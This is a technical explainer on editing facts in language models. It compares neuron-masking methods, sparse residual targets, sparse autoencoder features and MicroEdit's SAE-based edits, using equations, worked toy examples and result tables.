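NMKE looks for two kinds of neurons. Knowledge-general neurons have a positive score on many prompts, so NMKE ranks them by the number of such prompts. Knowledge-specific neurons matter a lot to at least one prompt, so NMKE ranks them by their highest score on any prompt.

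To support this distinction, Liu and colleagues silenced neurons in LLaMA-2-7B and tested the model on college biology questions from MMLU. Silencing the ten most important general neurons lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 4.2%, while silencing ten task-specific ones lowered it by only 2 points. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so at 4.2% the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers, and it often produced brackets or stray symbols instead. The general neurons therefore seem necessary for answering at all, but this doesn't show that they store knowledge of biology. The contrast was also weaker in high school chemistry, where silencing ten task-specific neurons lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.7%, about the level of guessing.

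The share of neurons that NMKE updates depends on how widely importance is spread. For n prompts and d neurons, it calculates

H_general = −(1 / (n log d)) Σ_j Σ_i P_ji log P_ji

where P_j turns the scores for prompt j into proportions that add up to 1. The specific neurons get a similar value, H_specific, based on each neuron's highest score. Both are normalized entropies. They are 0 if a single neuron has all the importance and 1 if every neuron has the same amount. NMKE then selects the top fraction

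ρ = a · H + b

of each ranking, with separate constants a and b for the two groups, and updates every neuron that appears in either selection.

The constants leave the entropy little influence. In the main comparison of selection strategies, the general share could vary only between 30% and 40%, and the specific share between 20% and 30%. On Llama-3-8B, NMKE's "sparse" update changed about 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each edited layer, or 42% to 51%.

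The mask could also weaken AlphaEdit's own protection. AlphaEdit leaves preserved outputs unchanged by balancing changes to many neurons against one another. NMKE deletes about half of those changes and, unlike NSE, does not solve again for the rest. Even so, it lasted much longer than AlphaEdit in a sequence of single ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Edits | Editor | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
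|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | AlphaEdit | 93 | 84 | 58 |
| 1,000 | NMKE | 95 | 85 | 77 |
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 32 | 28 | 6 |
| 2,000 | NMKE | 94 | 85 | 71 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5,000 | NMKE | 86 | 74 | 59 |

General ability followed the same pattern, and NMKE seems to have postponed the decline rather than prevented it. AlphaEdit's score on GSM8K was zero by 1,500 edits. With NMKE, the model scored 64% on GSM8K and 59% on MMLU after 3,000 edits, but those scores fell to 40% and 53% after 5,000.

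NMKE also did much less to protect similar facts. On CounterFact, it still succeeded on 98% of edited prompts after 2,000 edits, but its locality score had dropped to 38%, from 86% after the first ten edits.

NMKE's advantage over AlphaEdit depends heavily on the model. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to GPT2-XL, NMKE scored 90% on edited questions and 65% on unrelated ones, compared with 89% and 62% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B, NMKE scored 96% on edited questions and AlphaEdit scored 92%. AlphaEdit had not collapsed on either model, so there was less room for NMKE's neuron mask to improve the scores.

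### Does it matter which neurons the mask keeps?

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the update. These are the scores after 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct (in the main test above, NMKE scored 71 on unrelated questions instead of 74):

| Neurons updated | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (AlphaEdit) | 32 | 28 | 6 |
| All, each scaled by its attribution score | 72 | 61 | 19 |
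| Only those in both groups | 75 | 63 | 80 |
| Only those in exactly one group | 85 | 74 | 78 |
| Those in either group (NMKE) | 94 | 86 | 74 |

Unlike in NSE, completely excluding some neurons from the update clearly helped here. But every selection avoided collapse, including two with no neurons in common. Updating only the general neurons or only the specific ones also worked, with at least 80% of edits surviving. The entropy-guided share scored about one point higher than the next-best strategy. An attribution score that takes less compute did nearly as well as the main one and cut the time per edit from 30 seconds to 22, about the same as AlphaEdit.

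So the benefit may come largely from making smaller changes, regardless of which neurons they affect. AlphaEdit moved the layer 8 weights about twice as far from their original values as NMKE did (an average distance of 1.29 compared with 0.60), and weight growth is one known cause of collapse. Liu and colleagues didn't report a test with a random mask of the same size, which would help to separate the effect of smaller changes from the effect of choosing neurons by attribution. If the random mask protected the model equally well, attribution would add little.

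The difference between the two ablations also fits this explanation. NSE's other components already keep its updates under control, at least for 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so a mask can add little benefit. AlphaEdit, by contrast, was collapsing after 2,000 single edits, so almost any reduction in its updates might have helped.

### Making the target sparse instead

A neuron mask sets some columns of Δ to zero. Sparse target optimization (STO), the method in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, sets some rows to zero instead. A single edit has the form Δ = r vᵀ, so each zero in the residual r leaves one dimension of the layer's output unchanged, but every neuron's column can still change.

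The reason for working on r comes from the interaction between two edits a and b, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩ = (r_aᵀr_b)(v_aᵀv_b)

If the residuals are perpendicular, the updates neither reinforce nor cancel each other, even when the facts share neurons. DeltaEdit makes new residuals perpendicular to earlier ones directly, whereas STO makes each residual sparse on its own, in the hope that sparse residuals will overlap less. It adds one term to MEMIT's search for the target output m:

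minimize L_MEMIT(m) + λ₁ · ‖m − Wk‖₁

The new term is the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries. MEMIT already penalizes the squares of these entries, but a squared penalty pushes an entry toward zero more weakly as the entry shrinks. An absolute-value penalty pushes equally hard at any size, so it drives small entries toward zero and leaves large ones mostly intact.

For 2,000 CounterFact facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new term cut the average size of r_aᵀr_b from 541 to 251 and barely affected how well the targets produced the new answers. Shortening every residual by 32% without changing its direction would give the same reduction. The largest entries kept their size, so the residuals did not shrink uniformly, but comparing angles would show more clearly how much the directions separated.

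The effect on editing was large, as the next table shows for CounterFact edits to the same model. The last column shows how often the model's top token on unrelated prompts stayed the same after editing.

| Facts | Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | MEMIT | 92.3 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| 2,000 | MEMIT with STO | 99.9 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 5.7 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
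| 10,000 | MEMIT with STO | 59.0 | 32.0 | 19.7 |

STO also raised AlphaEdit's score in the last column from 38.2 to 71.1 for 2,000 facts. However, each test added all the facts in one joint update. The results therefore show less interference among facts added together, but they don't show that a model would still work after thousands of separate updates.

A stronger penalty also makes edits narrower. Tripling λ₁ raised the share of unchanged top tokens on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 70.0% to 82.8%, but lowered paraphrase accuracy from 71.7% to 62.0%.

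Sparse residuals can still overlap. The paper proves that two residuals are perpendicular with a probability of at least 1 minus the expected number of dimensions they share. If each used 20 of GPT2-XL's 1,600 output dimensions at random, they would share 0.25 on average, so the probability would be at least 75%. With 40 dimensions each, they would share 1 on average, and the lower bound would be zero. Real residuals aren't random, and two edits that both make "English" the answer probably need many of the same dimensions. Even when residuals are perpendicular, each edit can still disturb an old fact, and the shifts only add up more slowly.

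### When two facts need the same neuron

NSE selects overlapping sets of neurons for different facts. In layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, where NSE normally edits, Jiang and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.37 between consecutive edits. Stricter selection reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. In batches of 10, it was still 0.22 at p = 0.1, where NSE updates only the most active neurons.

Editing later layers reduced the overlap further, to 0.11 in layers 27 to 31, but the edits there succeeded on 86% of edited prompts instead of 96%. Jiang and colleagues gave no locality scores for those layers, so it isn't clear whether the lower overlap protected other facts.

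*In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) tested neuron selection on new facts that contradict what a model already knows. Updating selected neurons preserved more old knowledge than the existing methods it was compared with, but the model still lost much of it. Changing the number of neurons (4,000, 8,000 or 20,000) did not consistently improve the results.

A mask can only switch a neuron's update on or off. If two facts both activate neuron j, updating it changes the output for both, and skipping it may weaken the edit. To change how neuron j contributes to one fact but not the other, an editor needs units that activate differently for the two facts.

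## Do sparse autoencoder features separate facts better than neurons?

The best-known tool for finding such units, called features, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that MicroEdit attaches to a model. If the facts about Watts Humphrey and USS Leedstown share neurons but use different features, an editor could change what Humphrey's features contribute without changing the ship's.

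### How does a sparse autoencoder work?

For an activation vector x, a top-k SAE computes

f = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

e = x − x̂

The encoder matrix E gives every feature a score, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK sets all but the k largest scores to zero. The resulting values f_j are the features' activations. Each feature has a decoder vector d_j, and the SAE sums these vectors, weighted by their activations, to get the reconstruction x̂. The reconstruction error e is the part of x missing from x̂.

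Training minimizes ‖e‖² over millions of activations, without any labels for what the features should mean. Older SAEs have no TopK step. Their training instead penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which also pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has entries. For example, some widely used SAEs for Gemma-2 9B rewrite a vector of 3,584 entries with 16,384 features.

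In the earlier layer with two neurons, the three concepts had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE for this layer could have one feature per concept and use these directions both to score the input and to rebuild it. We set the offsets to zero and k to 1.

| What the layer represents | x | Scores | f | x̂ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
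| Concept 1, plus concept 2 at strength 0.6 | (0.7, 0.52) | 0.7, 0.1, −0.8 | 0.7, 0, 0 | (0.7, 0) | (0, 0.52) |

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, but when a concept appears alone, only its own feature is active. In the second row, the SAE misses concept 2, and what remains of it ends up in the error, e. A system that inserts an SAE into a model can add e back so that the model loses nothing, but an editor has no feature for changing that part of the vector.

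If an editor adds a vector r to d₁, the output shifts by f₁r, which is r for concept 1 alone and zero for concept 2 or concept 3 alone. No update to the layer's own output matrix could do this, because its shifts for the three concepts must add up to zero. The SAE avoids this limit because ReLU and TopK discard some of the scores, which makes f a nonlinear function of x. This also means the edit can't be merged into the original matrix afterwards, so the SAE has to stay in the model.

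A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. An SAE receives a vector and reproduces that same vector. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and reproduces the layer's output:

SAE: minimize ‖x − x̂‖²

Transcoder: minimize ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

where ŷ is the transcoder's output. An SAE feature describes part of what a vector contains. A transcoder feature links a pattern in the layer's input to a vector that the layer writes in response, so it is closer to the key-value picture of an MLP.

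### Why should a feature have only one meaning?

The argument that SAE features have single meanings depends on each activation combining a few concepts out of many thousands. If an SAE can use only k features at a time, it will usually reconstruct activations best when each common concept has its own decoder vector. A feature that mixed bananas with geocentric astronomy would add some astronomy to the reconstruction of every passage about bananas, and the SAE would need a second feature to cancel it. An MLP layer can use thousands of neurons at once, so it is under much less pressure to give each concept its own neuron.

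But training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, whether or not those features are meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, with one active feature at a time, by having a separate entry for each activation.

They also describe a more realistic problem, known as feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate "pig" and "mammal" features has to activate both for a passage about pigs. It can activate just the "pig" feature if that feature's decoder vector also includes the mammal direction, and the "mammal" feature then responds only to mammals other than pigs. In the same way, a feature for words starting with S might respond to all but an arbitrary 5% of them. An edit attached to such a feature would fail on the same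 exceptions.

The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on its random starting point. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that two SAEs trained on the same Llama-3-8B activations from different starting points shared only about 30% of their features. At least some features must therefore belong to just one of several possible ways to divide up the same activations.

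Even a feature with one clear meaning, such as "American universities", can be involved in thousands of facts. A dictionary of 16,384 features has to cover all the text a model reads, so it is very unlikely to include one for where Watts Humphrey studied. An editor would have to rely on a combination of features that rarely occurs elsewhere.

### Can features move Paris to Japan?

RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a set of units controls one attribute of an entity without affecting its other attributes. The SAEBench version works like this:

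1. Run the model on prompts about Paris and Tokyo, and encode the activation at each city's name with the SAE.
2. Copy the values of selected features from Tokyo to Paris. A mask, trained on examples, determines which features to copy.
3. Decode the result, put it back into the model, and let the model complete sentences about Paris.

If the selected features carry only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attribute stays the same. A method that changes nothing can score 50, because the other attribute stays the same.

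This tests how the model represents attributes, but a good factual edit might also change related attributes. If Paris moved to Japan, for example, its continent should change too.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran an early comparison on 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. They tested four public SAEs. They also tested directions found by a supervised method, which learns from examples how to rotate the activation space so that country and continent come apart. These are the results at layer 1 when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent:

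| Units copied | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Apollo SAEs (two versions) | 84 and 86 | 24 and 33 | 54 and 59 |
| Supervised directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, both in that layer and in others. But the study's "neurons" are individual entries of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP, so the study doesn't directly compare features with the units that ROME or NSE would edit.

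The neuron score of 71 also overstates how well the neurons separate the two attributes. To change the country, the mask copied 89% of the entries, which replaces Paris almost entirely with Tokyo. The continent then stays the same mainly when the two cities share one. When the aim was instead to change the continent and keep the country, the mask copied only 12% of the entries. The country stayed the same 97% of the time, and the continent was right 48% of the time. If about half of the city pairs share a continent, copying everything or nothing would produce similar scores. So the neurons and the best SAE probably did little to separate the two attributes, although the supervised directions show that separation was possible.

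Poor reconstruction may explain part of the other SAEs' results. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction and changed nothing else, the model kept about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE.

Both the SAEs and the tests have improved since then. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including RAVEL. Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. They learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, which reduces absorption. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than some of the other designs, so a low reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well an SAE separates attributes.

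Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable features, but for most SAE designs they isolated concepts less well. Scores on RAVEL also tended to be higher with more than 400 active features, while researchers usually work with 20 to 200. An editor that changes only a few features may therefore be using SAEs in a range where attributes are harder to separate.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a single SAE feature predicted labeled concepts in a text much better than a single entry of the residual stream, which was right 65% of the time. But detecting a concept is easier than changing it in isolation. The paper also notes that other methods beat SAEs on several of its benchmark's tasks. Some of the measures may also be unreliable. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study that found that several SAE benchmark measures were noisy and sometimes failed to track whether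 an SAE had recovered the true features.

### Do features control what a model writes?

In steering, researchers hold a feature's activation at a high value while the model generates text, to test whether the feature affects the output. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, concluded that SAEs did worse at this than even simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the problem was mostly the choice of features. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site and steered Gemma-2 9B with them, adding the reconstruction error back so that only the chosen feature changed.

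A language model then rated the answers for fluency, following the instruction and including the topic. At several sites, steering with these features came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA. It still scored lower than asking the model to mention the topic. Earlier attempts to steer with features had worked much less well, so the result is good evidence that the right features can influence a model's output in line with their labels.

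Part of the gain may come from tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while the original benchmark used one strength for all. They also kept only features that matched common topics well. Getting a model to bring up baseball is also a much looser goal than changing one player's team without changing any other player's. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

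### When the most important features are the wrong ones

Delisle and Tan found that a common way of choosing features can fail completely. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take on very large values at certain tokens. These massive activations can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. An SAE can then explain nearly all of the variance just by reproducing that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

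The dominant direction also has no unique breakdown into features. Suppose it is (1, 0) and an activation has length 100 along it. One feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and activation 100 reproduces it exactly. So do two features with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and activations of 62.5:

62.5 · (0.8, 0.6) + 62.5 · (0.8, −0.6) = (100, 0)

The vertical parts of the two features cancel, so removing one feature to measure its importance leaves a vertical error of 37.5. The feature then seems very important, though its decoder vector may have no meaning of its own.

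TopK does not favor either solution, because it limits only how many features are active. A penalty on the sum of the activations favors the single feature, because its total is 100 instead of 125. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

They then tested whether important features could control grammar. For each SAE, they took the 50 features whose removal damaged the model most and picked the five that best switched its choice between "is" and "are". They copied these features' activations from a sentence with a different subject. An edit succeeded if it changed the verb, but copying the activations from a sentence where only some other noun had changed did not change it.

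| Model | Standard SAE | Same SAE, leaving out features aligned with the dominant direction | SAE trained without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

With the standard method, the five features never produced a successful edit in four of the five models. But the third column uses the same dictionaries as the second, so the dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen did contain useful features, which the standard method ranked too low to select. Doubling the size of the change raised success in the third column to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while the features selected by the standard method still almost never produced a successful edit. Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, did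 not have this problem.

The test doesn't include neurons, so it can't show whether features separate facts better. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with about 100 neurons. In Gemma, five features controlled it about two-thirds of the time, but the two results come from different models and tests.

Fact editors may avoid the problem in some models, since they usually work at the last token of the subject. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An editor that ranks features by the damage their removal causes would therefore need to check each model for this problem.

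### Do SAE directions suit weight changes?

Copying or clamping features changes activations while the model runs. The most direct way to make a lasting change with features would be to compute an ordinary weight update and keep only the parts that lie along the relevant decoder vectors.

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried this on a model's mathematical skill. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 3,865 number theory problems and recorded the change in each layer's weights, ΔW. For each SAE feature, they divided its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects. They then projected ΔW onto the decoder vectors of the features with high ratios.

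They also used the ratios more simply, by picking the 14 of the model's 34 layers that contained the most specialized features and adding the full ΔW only there.

| Update | Number theory accuracy | Subjects with a significant gain, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | |
| Full ΔW in all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| Projected ΔW in selected layers | 33.9% | 0 |
| Full ΔW in selected layers | 39.4% | 5 |

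The projection kept about 2.1% of the update's norm with a dictionary of 16,384 features and 3.5% with one of 262,144. Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are useful for inspecting a model but not for editing it. In their view, decoder vectors, which describe how a model represents information, have a different geometry from weight changes, which describe how it computes.

This projection failed in the experiment, but the evidence does not fully support the explanation given for the failure. The columns of an MLP's output matrix and the decoder vectors of an SAE trained on the residual stream are both vectors in that stream, so they can be compared directly. A dictionary with several times more features than the stream has dimensions will almost certainly span the whole space, so projecting onto the span of all its features would lose nothing.

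The loss must therefore depend on how many directions the projection kept. The paper labels its main projections "rank-3". If that means three directions per layer, the result is close to what chance would give. The model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and three random directions would keep about

√(3 / 2,560) ≈ 3.4%

of a matrix's norm. The paper's formula doesn't settle the matter, because as printed it produces a single number instead of a matrix. The projected update was also some 30 to 50 times smaller than the original, so it might have failed because it was too weak, even if its direction was useful.

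The evidence for using SAEs to choose layers is better but not conclusive. Adding the update to 11 middle layers, chosen without an SAE, also improved performance on number theory significantly, though by less. Raising the cutoff for specialization from 4.0 to 4.5 removed most of the gain. The study covered one model. Its update came from thousands of problems, while a factual edit usually comes from one sentence.

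Most importantly for fact editing, Lei and colleagues filtered an existing update, whereas MicroEdit trains new decoder vectors inside an SAE. A projected ΔW is still a fixed matrix that acts on every input, so it lacks the step that made features useful in the three-concept example, where the change took effect only when its feature was active.

### Using features to limit a weight change

SAEs can also help during training by measuring which parts of a model's activations are changing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this in *SAE-FD* to teach a model a series of tasks while keeping its features on earlier tasks close to their old values.

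Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, developed a version that needs no data from earlier tasks. It first finds the features that the new task uses. During fine-tuning, it measures each feature's drift, meaning the average change in its activation compared with the original model, and adds a penalty:

penalty = (β / F) Σ_j p_j · max(0, drift_j − ε)²

F is the number of features, β sets the strength of the penalty, and p_j is close to 1 for features that the new task doesn't use. Drift below ε isn't penalized. A second term makes sure the features the task does use change by at least a minimum amount. Any of the weights can change, and the finished model doesn't contain the SAE.

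After Gemma-2 9B had learned eight tasks in a row, its average score was 0.539 with this method and 0.379 with no protection. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that penalizes changes to important weights, reached 0.524. The difference between 0.539 and 0.524 is within the variation across training runs. A method that adds separate weights for each task reached 0.627.

The paper's measurements of neurons and features are more relevant to entanglement than these scores. Ning and colleagues broke down each neuron's output vector into SAE features and found that the median neuron involved 500 to 1,350 of them, depending on the layer. They then took the 5% of units (neurons or features) most relevant to each of two tasks and trained a classifier to predict each unit's task from its direction. The classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50 for neurons, where 0.5 is chance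 and 1 is perfect.

In another test, they calculated how strongly protecting one task's units would restrict the features of a different task. The effect on the other task was 91% to 96% as strong as on the intended one with neurons, compared with 43% to 61% with features.

This is the clearest evidence here that features are more selective than neurons, and unlike the RAVEL study, it uses neurons from the model's own MLPs. The comparison isn't quite even, because Ning and colleagues chose features by how active they were and neurons by how sensitive the training loss was to their weights. They also tested how well features and neurons separate whole tasks, such as code completion and German text simplification. Two facts about where people studied are far more alike than those tasks, and the features of different medical tasks overlapped more than those of unrelated tasks.

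It is also unclear whether this kind of protection works because features have single meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) used SAEs to protect old knowledge in image models. Dictionaries smaller than the activation vector worked about as well as much larger ones, although the smaller ones cannot give every concept its own feature.

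### Splitting the weights themselves

Another option is to find units in the weights that match features from the start. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split a weight matrix into many simple components and let a feature determine when each one is active:

Wx ≈ g₁u₁(v₁ᵀx) + g₂u₂(v₂ᵀx) + g₃u₃(v₃ᵀx) + …

Component c reads the input along v_c and writes along u_c. The switch g_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise. Training fits the features and components together, so that the features reconstruct the model's activations and the components reconstruct the matrix's output. A transcoder is a special case in which each component reads along the same direction that activates its feature.

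To test whether the components allow precise edits, they picked a target feature from a separately trained SAE, found the components that affected it most, and removed them from the weights. They measured precision as the change in the target feature divided by the change in other features, and compared it with the precision of removing the same number of random components. In one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, the full method was 6.7 times as precise as random removal for a single target and 11.1 times as precise for groups of targets. The transcoder version was 2.5 and 2.0 times as precise as random removal. In a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder version did better than the full method, with ratios of 4.3 and 4.0 compared with 2.7 and 1.8.

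These results weaken the argument that features and weights are incompatible. They suggest that the two fit together better when training links them than when someone projects a finished update onto a finished dictionary. The edits were still far from precise. For single targets in Qwen, the change in the target feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others. The test also only removed components, whereas a factual edit has to add a new answer.

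## How does MicroEdit use a sparse autoencoder to change a fact?

MicroEdit gives the model a new answer by changing the decoder vectors of a few SAE features, which Wang and colleagues call neurons. It updates only parameters in the added SAE and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. We can follow the method through one of the paper's sample edits, the question about Watts Humphrey's university.

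### From the question to the features

For LLaMA-3-8B, MicroEdit uses *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, a public set of SAEs for the residual stream at different layers. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained them on RedPajama, a large open text corpus. MicroEdit uses the SAE for layer 30, near the end of the model's 32 layers.

Let z be the residual stream after that layer at one token of the Humphrey question. The SAE computes

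f = TopK(Ez + c)

ẑ = b + the sum of f_j d_j over the k active features

For this model, k is 192, the value used to train the SAE. The vector ẑ then replaces z, and the rest of the model runs on ẑ. MicroEdit trains the decoder vectors d_j until ẑ leads the model to output "University of Michigan".

### Training the decoder vectors

The main loss for this edit is

L_edit = −log P(University of Michigan | ẑ)

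The model and the SAE's encoder stay frozen. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to ẑ, which shows how ẑ should move to make the new answer more likely. By the chain rule, the gradient for each decoder vector is

∂L/∂d_j = f_j g

A feature with zero activation has zero gradient, so its vector stays the same. MicroEdit also applies an explicit mask M, which is 1 for active features and 0 for the others:

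W_new = W_old − η (M ⊙ G)

Here W holds the decoder vectors, G holds their gradients, η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In plain gradient descent this mask makes no difference, because the entries it removes are already zero as a result of TopK.

Since nothing before the decoder changes, the activations f stay the same throughout training. If only one token matters, the steps of plain gradient descent therefore add up to

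Δd_j = f_j w

where w is −η times the sum of the gradients g. The edited token's output shifts by r = (f · f)w. Another token with activations f′ shifts by

r · (f′ · f) / (f · f)

This is ROME's formula with feature activations as keys and the identity matrix in place of C. MicroEdit has nothing like C to protect ordinary text, and its loss includes no unrelated questions or earlier edits, so it depends on sparsity to keep the overlaps small. Two tokens with no active features in common have an overlap of exactly zero, which is rare with dense neuron activations. But active features almost always have positive activations, so the overlaps are almost never negative, and shifts from different edits can usually cancel only if their residuals point in different directions.

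The experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so how far a feature's vector moves depends less on the feature's activation. On Adam's first step, every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate, 0.00005, however small the gradient. A feature that barely made the top 192 can therefore change as much as the most active one. If the same feature is very active in a question about USS Leedstown, the Humphrey edit could affect that question more than we would expect from the formula.

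### Why does the change depend on so few vectors?

The change to the residual stream, ẑ − z, usually isn't a weighted sum of the selected decoder vectors, although Wang and colleagues argue that it must be. The difference ẑ − b is such a sum, but z usually has parts that no combination of 192 vectors can reproduce in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Replacing z with ẑ removes those parts.

What does depend only on the selected vectors is the difference between the edited and unedited SAE's outputs:

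ẑ_edited − ẑ_unedited = the sum of f_j Δd_j over the active features

Even this difference can point in any direction, because training can move the decoder vectors outside their original span. Sparsity limits which inputs an edit can affect much more than it limits how the edit can change the output.

### Why does the switch look for a small distance?

An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so sending every question through it would change some answers even before the first edit. The size of this effect needs checking for each SAE. In the documentation for its training library, EleutherAI lists testing SAEs inside a model as a planned feature.

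MicroEdit therefore has a switch, which uses the average reconstruction distance (ARD). For n tokens,

ARD = (1 / (αn)) Σ_s ‖ẑ_s − z_s‖²

where α is a scaling factor of 600. If the ARD is at or below a threshold τ, the model continues from ẑ. Otherwise it continues from z, and the SAE has no effect.

On LLaMA-3-8B, the threshold τ is 0.55 for sequences of at least 100 edits and 0.5 for shorter ones. An ARD of 0.55 corresponds to an average squared distance of 330 per token. On Mistral-7B, the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.1, respectively.

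It may seem odd that the edited path is for inputs the SAE changes least. The idea comes from anomaly detection, where a poor reconstruction is a sign of an unfamiliar input. MicroEdit trains the SAE to reconstruct edited questions unusually well, so a small distance suggests that a question is about an edited fact. But the edit also has to move ẑ far enough from z to change the answer. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to train for both goals at once, so each edit has two stages:

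1. Train the selected decoder vectors to reduce the ARD alone.
2. Train them on the sum of the ARD and L_edit.

A toy SAE with one active feature shows why the first stage helps. The feature's activation equals the first entry of z, and its decoder vector is (1, 0). The switch accepts squared distances up to 12, and the model gives the new answer once the first entry reaches 13.

For the Humphrey question, let z be (10, 4). The SAE returns (10, 0), which is a squared distance of 16 from z. Training only for the new answer could change the decoder vector to (1.3, 0), so that the SAE returns (13, 0). That output would produce the new answer if the model used it, but its squared distance from z is 25, so the switch would bypass the SAE and the edit would have no effect.

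With two stages, the decoder vector first becomes (1, 0.4), which reproduces z exactly, and then (1.3, 0.4). The output is now (13, 4), at a squared distance of only 9 from z. The next table shows how this affects two unrelated questions that activate the same feature.

| Question | z | ẑ before the edit (squared distance) | ẑ after the edit (squared distance) | Path after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
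| Humphrey | (10, 4) | (10, 0) (16) | (13, 4) (9) | SAE |
| Unrelated, feature equally active | (10, −1) | (10, 0) (1) | (13, 4) (34) | Original |
| Unrelated, feature half as active | (5, −1) | (5, 0) (1) | (6.5, 2) (11.25) | SAE |

The edit disturbs the second question so much that the switch sends it down the original path, where the edit can't affect its answer. The edit disturbs the third question less, so it stays on the edited path and its answer might change. The switch therefore prevents large disturbances better than small ones, and it can't detect whether a small one moves the model toward a wrong answer.

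The same mechanism can undo earlier edits. If an earlier edit had changed the answer to the second question, the Humphrey edit would have switched that edit off, and the model would have gone back to its original answer. Interference in MicroEdit should therefore often appear as lost edits, even when unrelated answers stay intact.

### Where does the threshold come from?

Wang and colleagues first set τ to 0.55, the average ARD of 1,000 samples at layer 30. They kept this value after comparing several thresholds.

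An average is an unusual cutoff because some of the samples used to compute it must fall at or below it. Those samples would go through the SAE even if they had nothing to do with an edit. If the distances were spread evenly around the average, about half the samples would do so. The real proportion depends on the distribution and on what text the samples came from, which the paper doesn't specify.

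The ARD can also vary with the type of text. A threshold that separates edited ZsRE questions from unrelated ones might let too much computer code through the SAE, or too few paraphrases. MicroEdit has no separate test of whether a question concerns an edited fact.

### How many weights does an edit change?

The residual streams of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 dimensions, so each decoder vector has 4,096 weights. Wang and colleagues use a smaller public dictionary for Mistral-7B than for LLaMA-3-8B and keep more features active. The counts below are calculated from these settings.

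| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 30 | 24 |
| Features in the dictionary | 131,072 | 65,536 |
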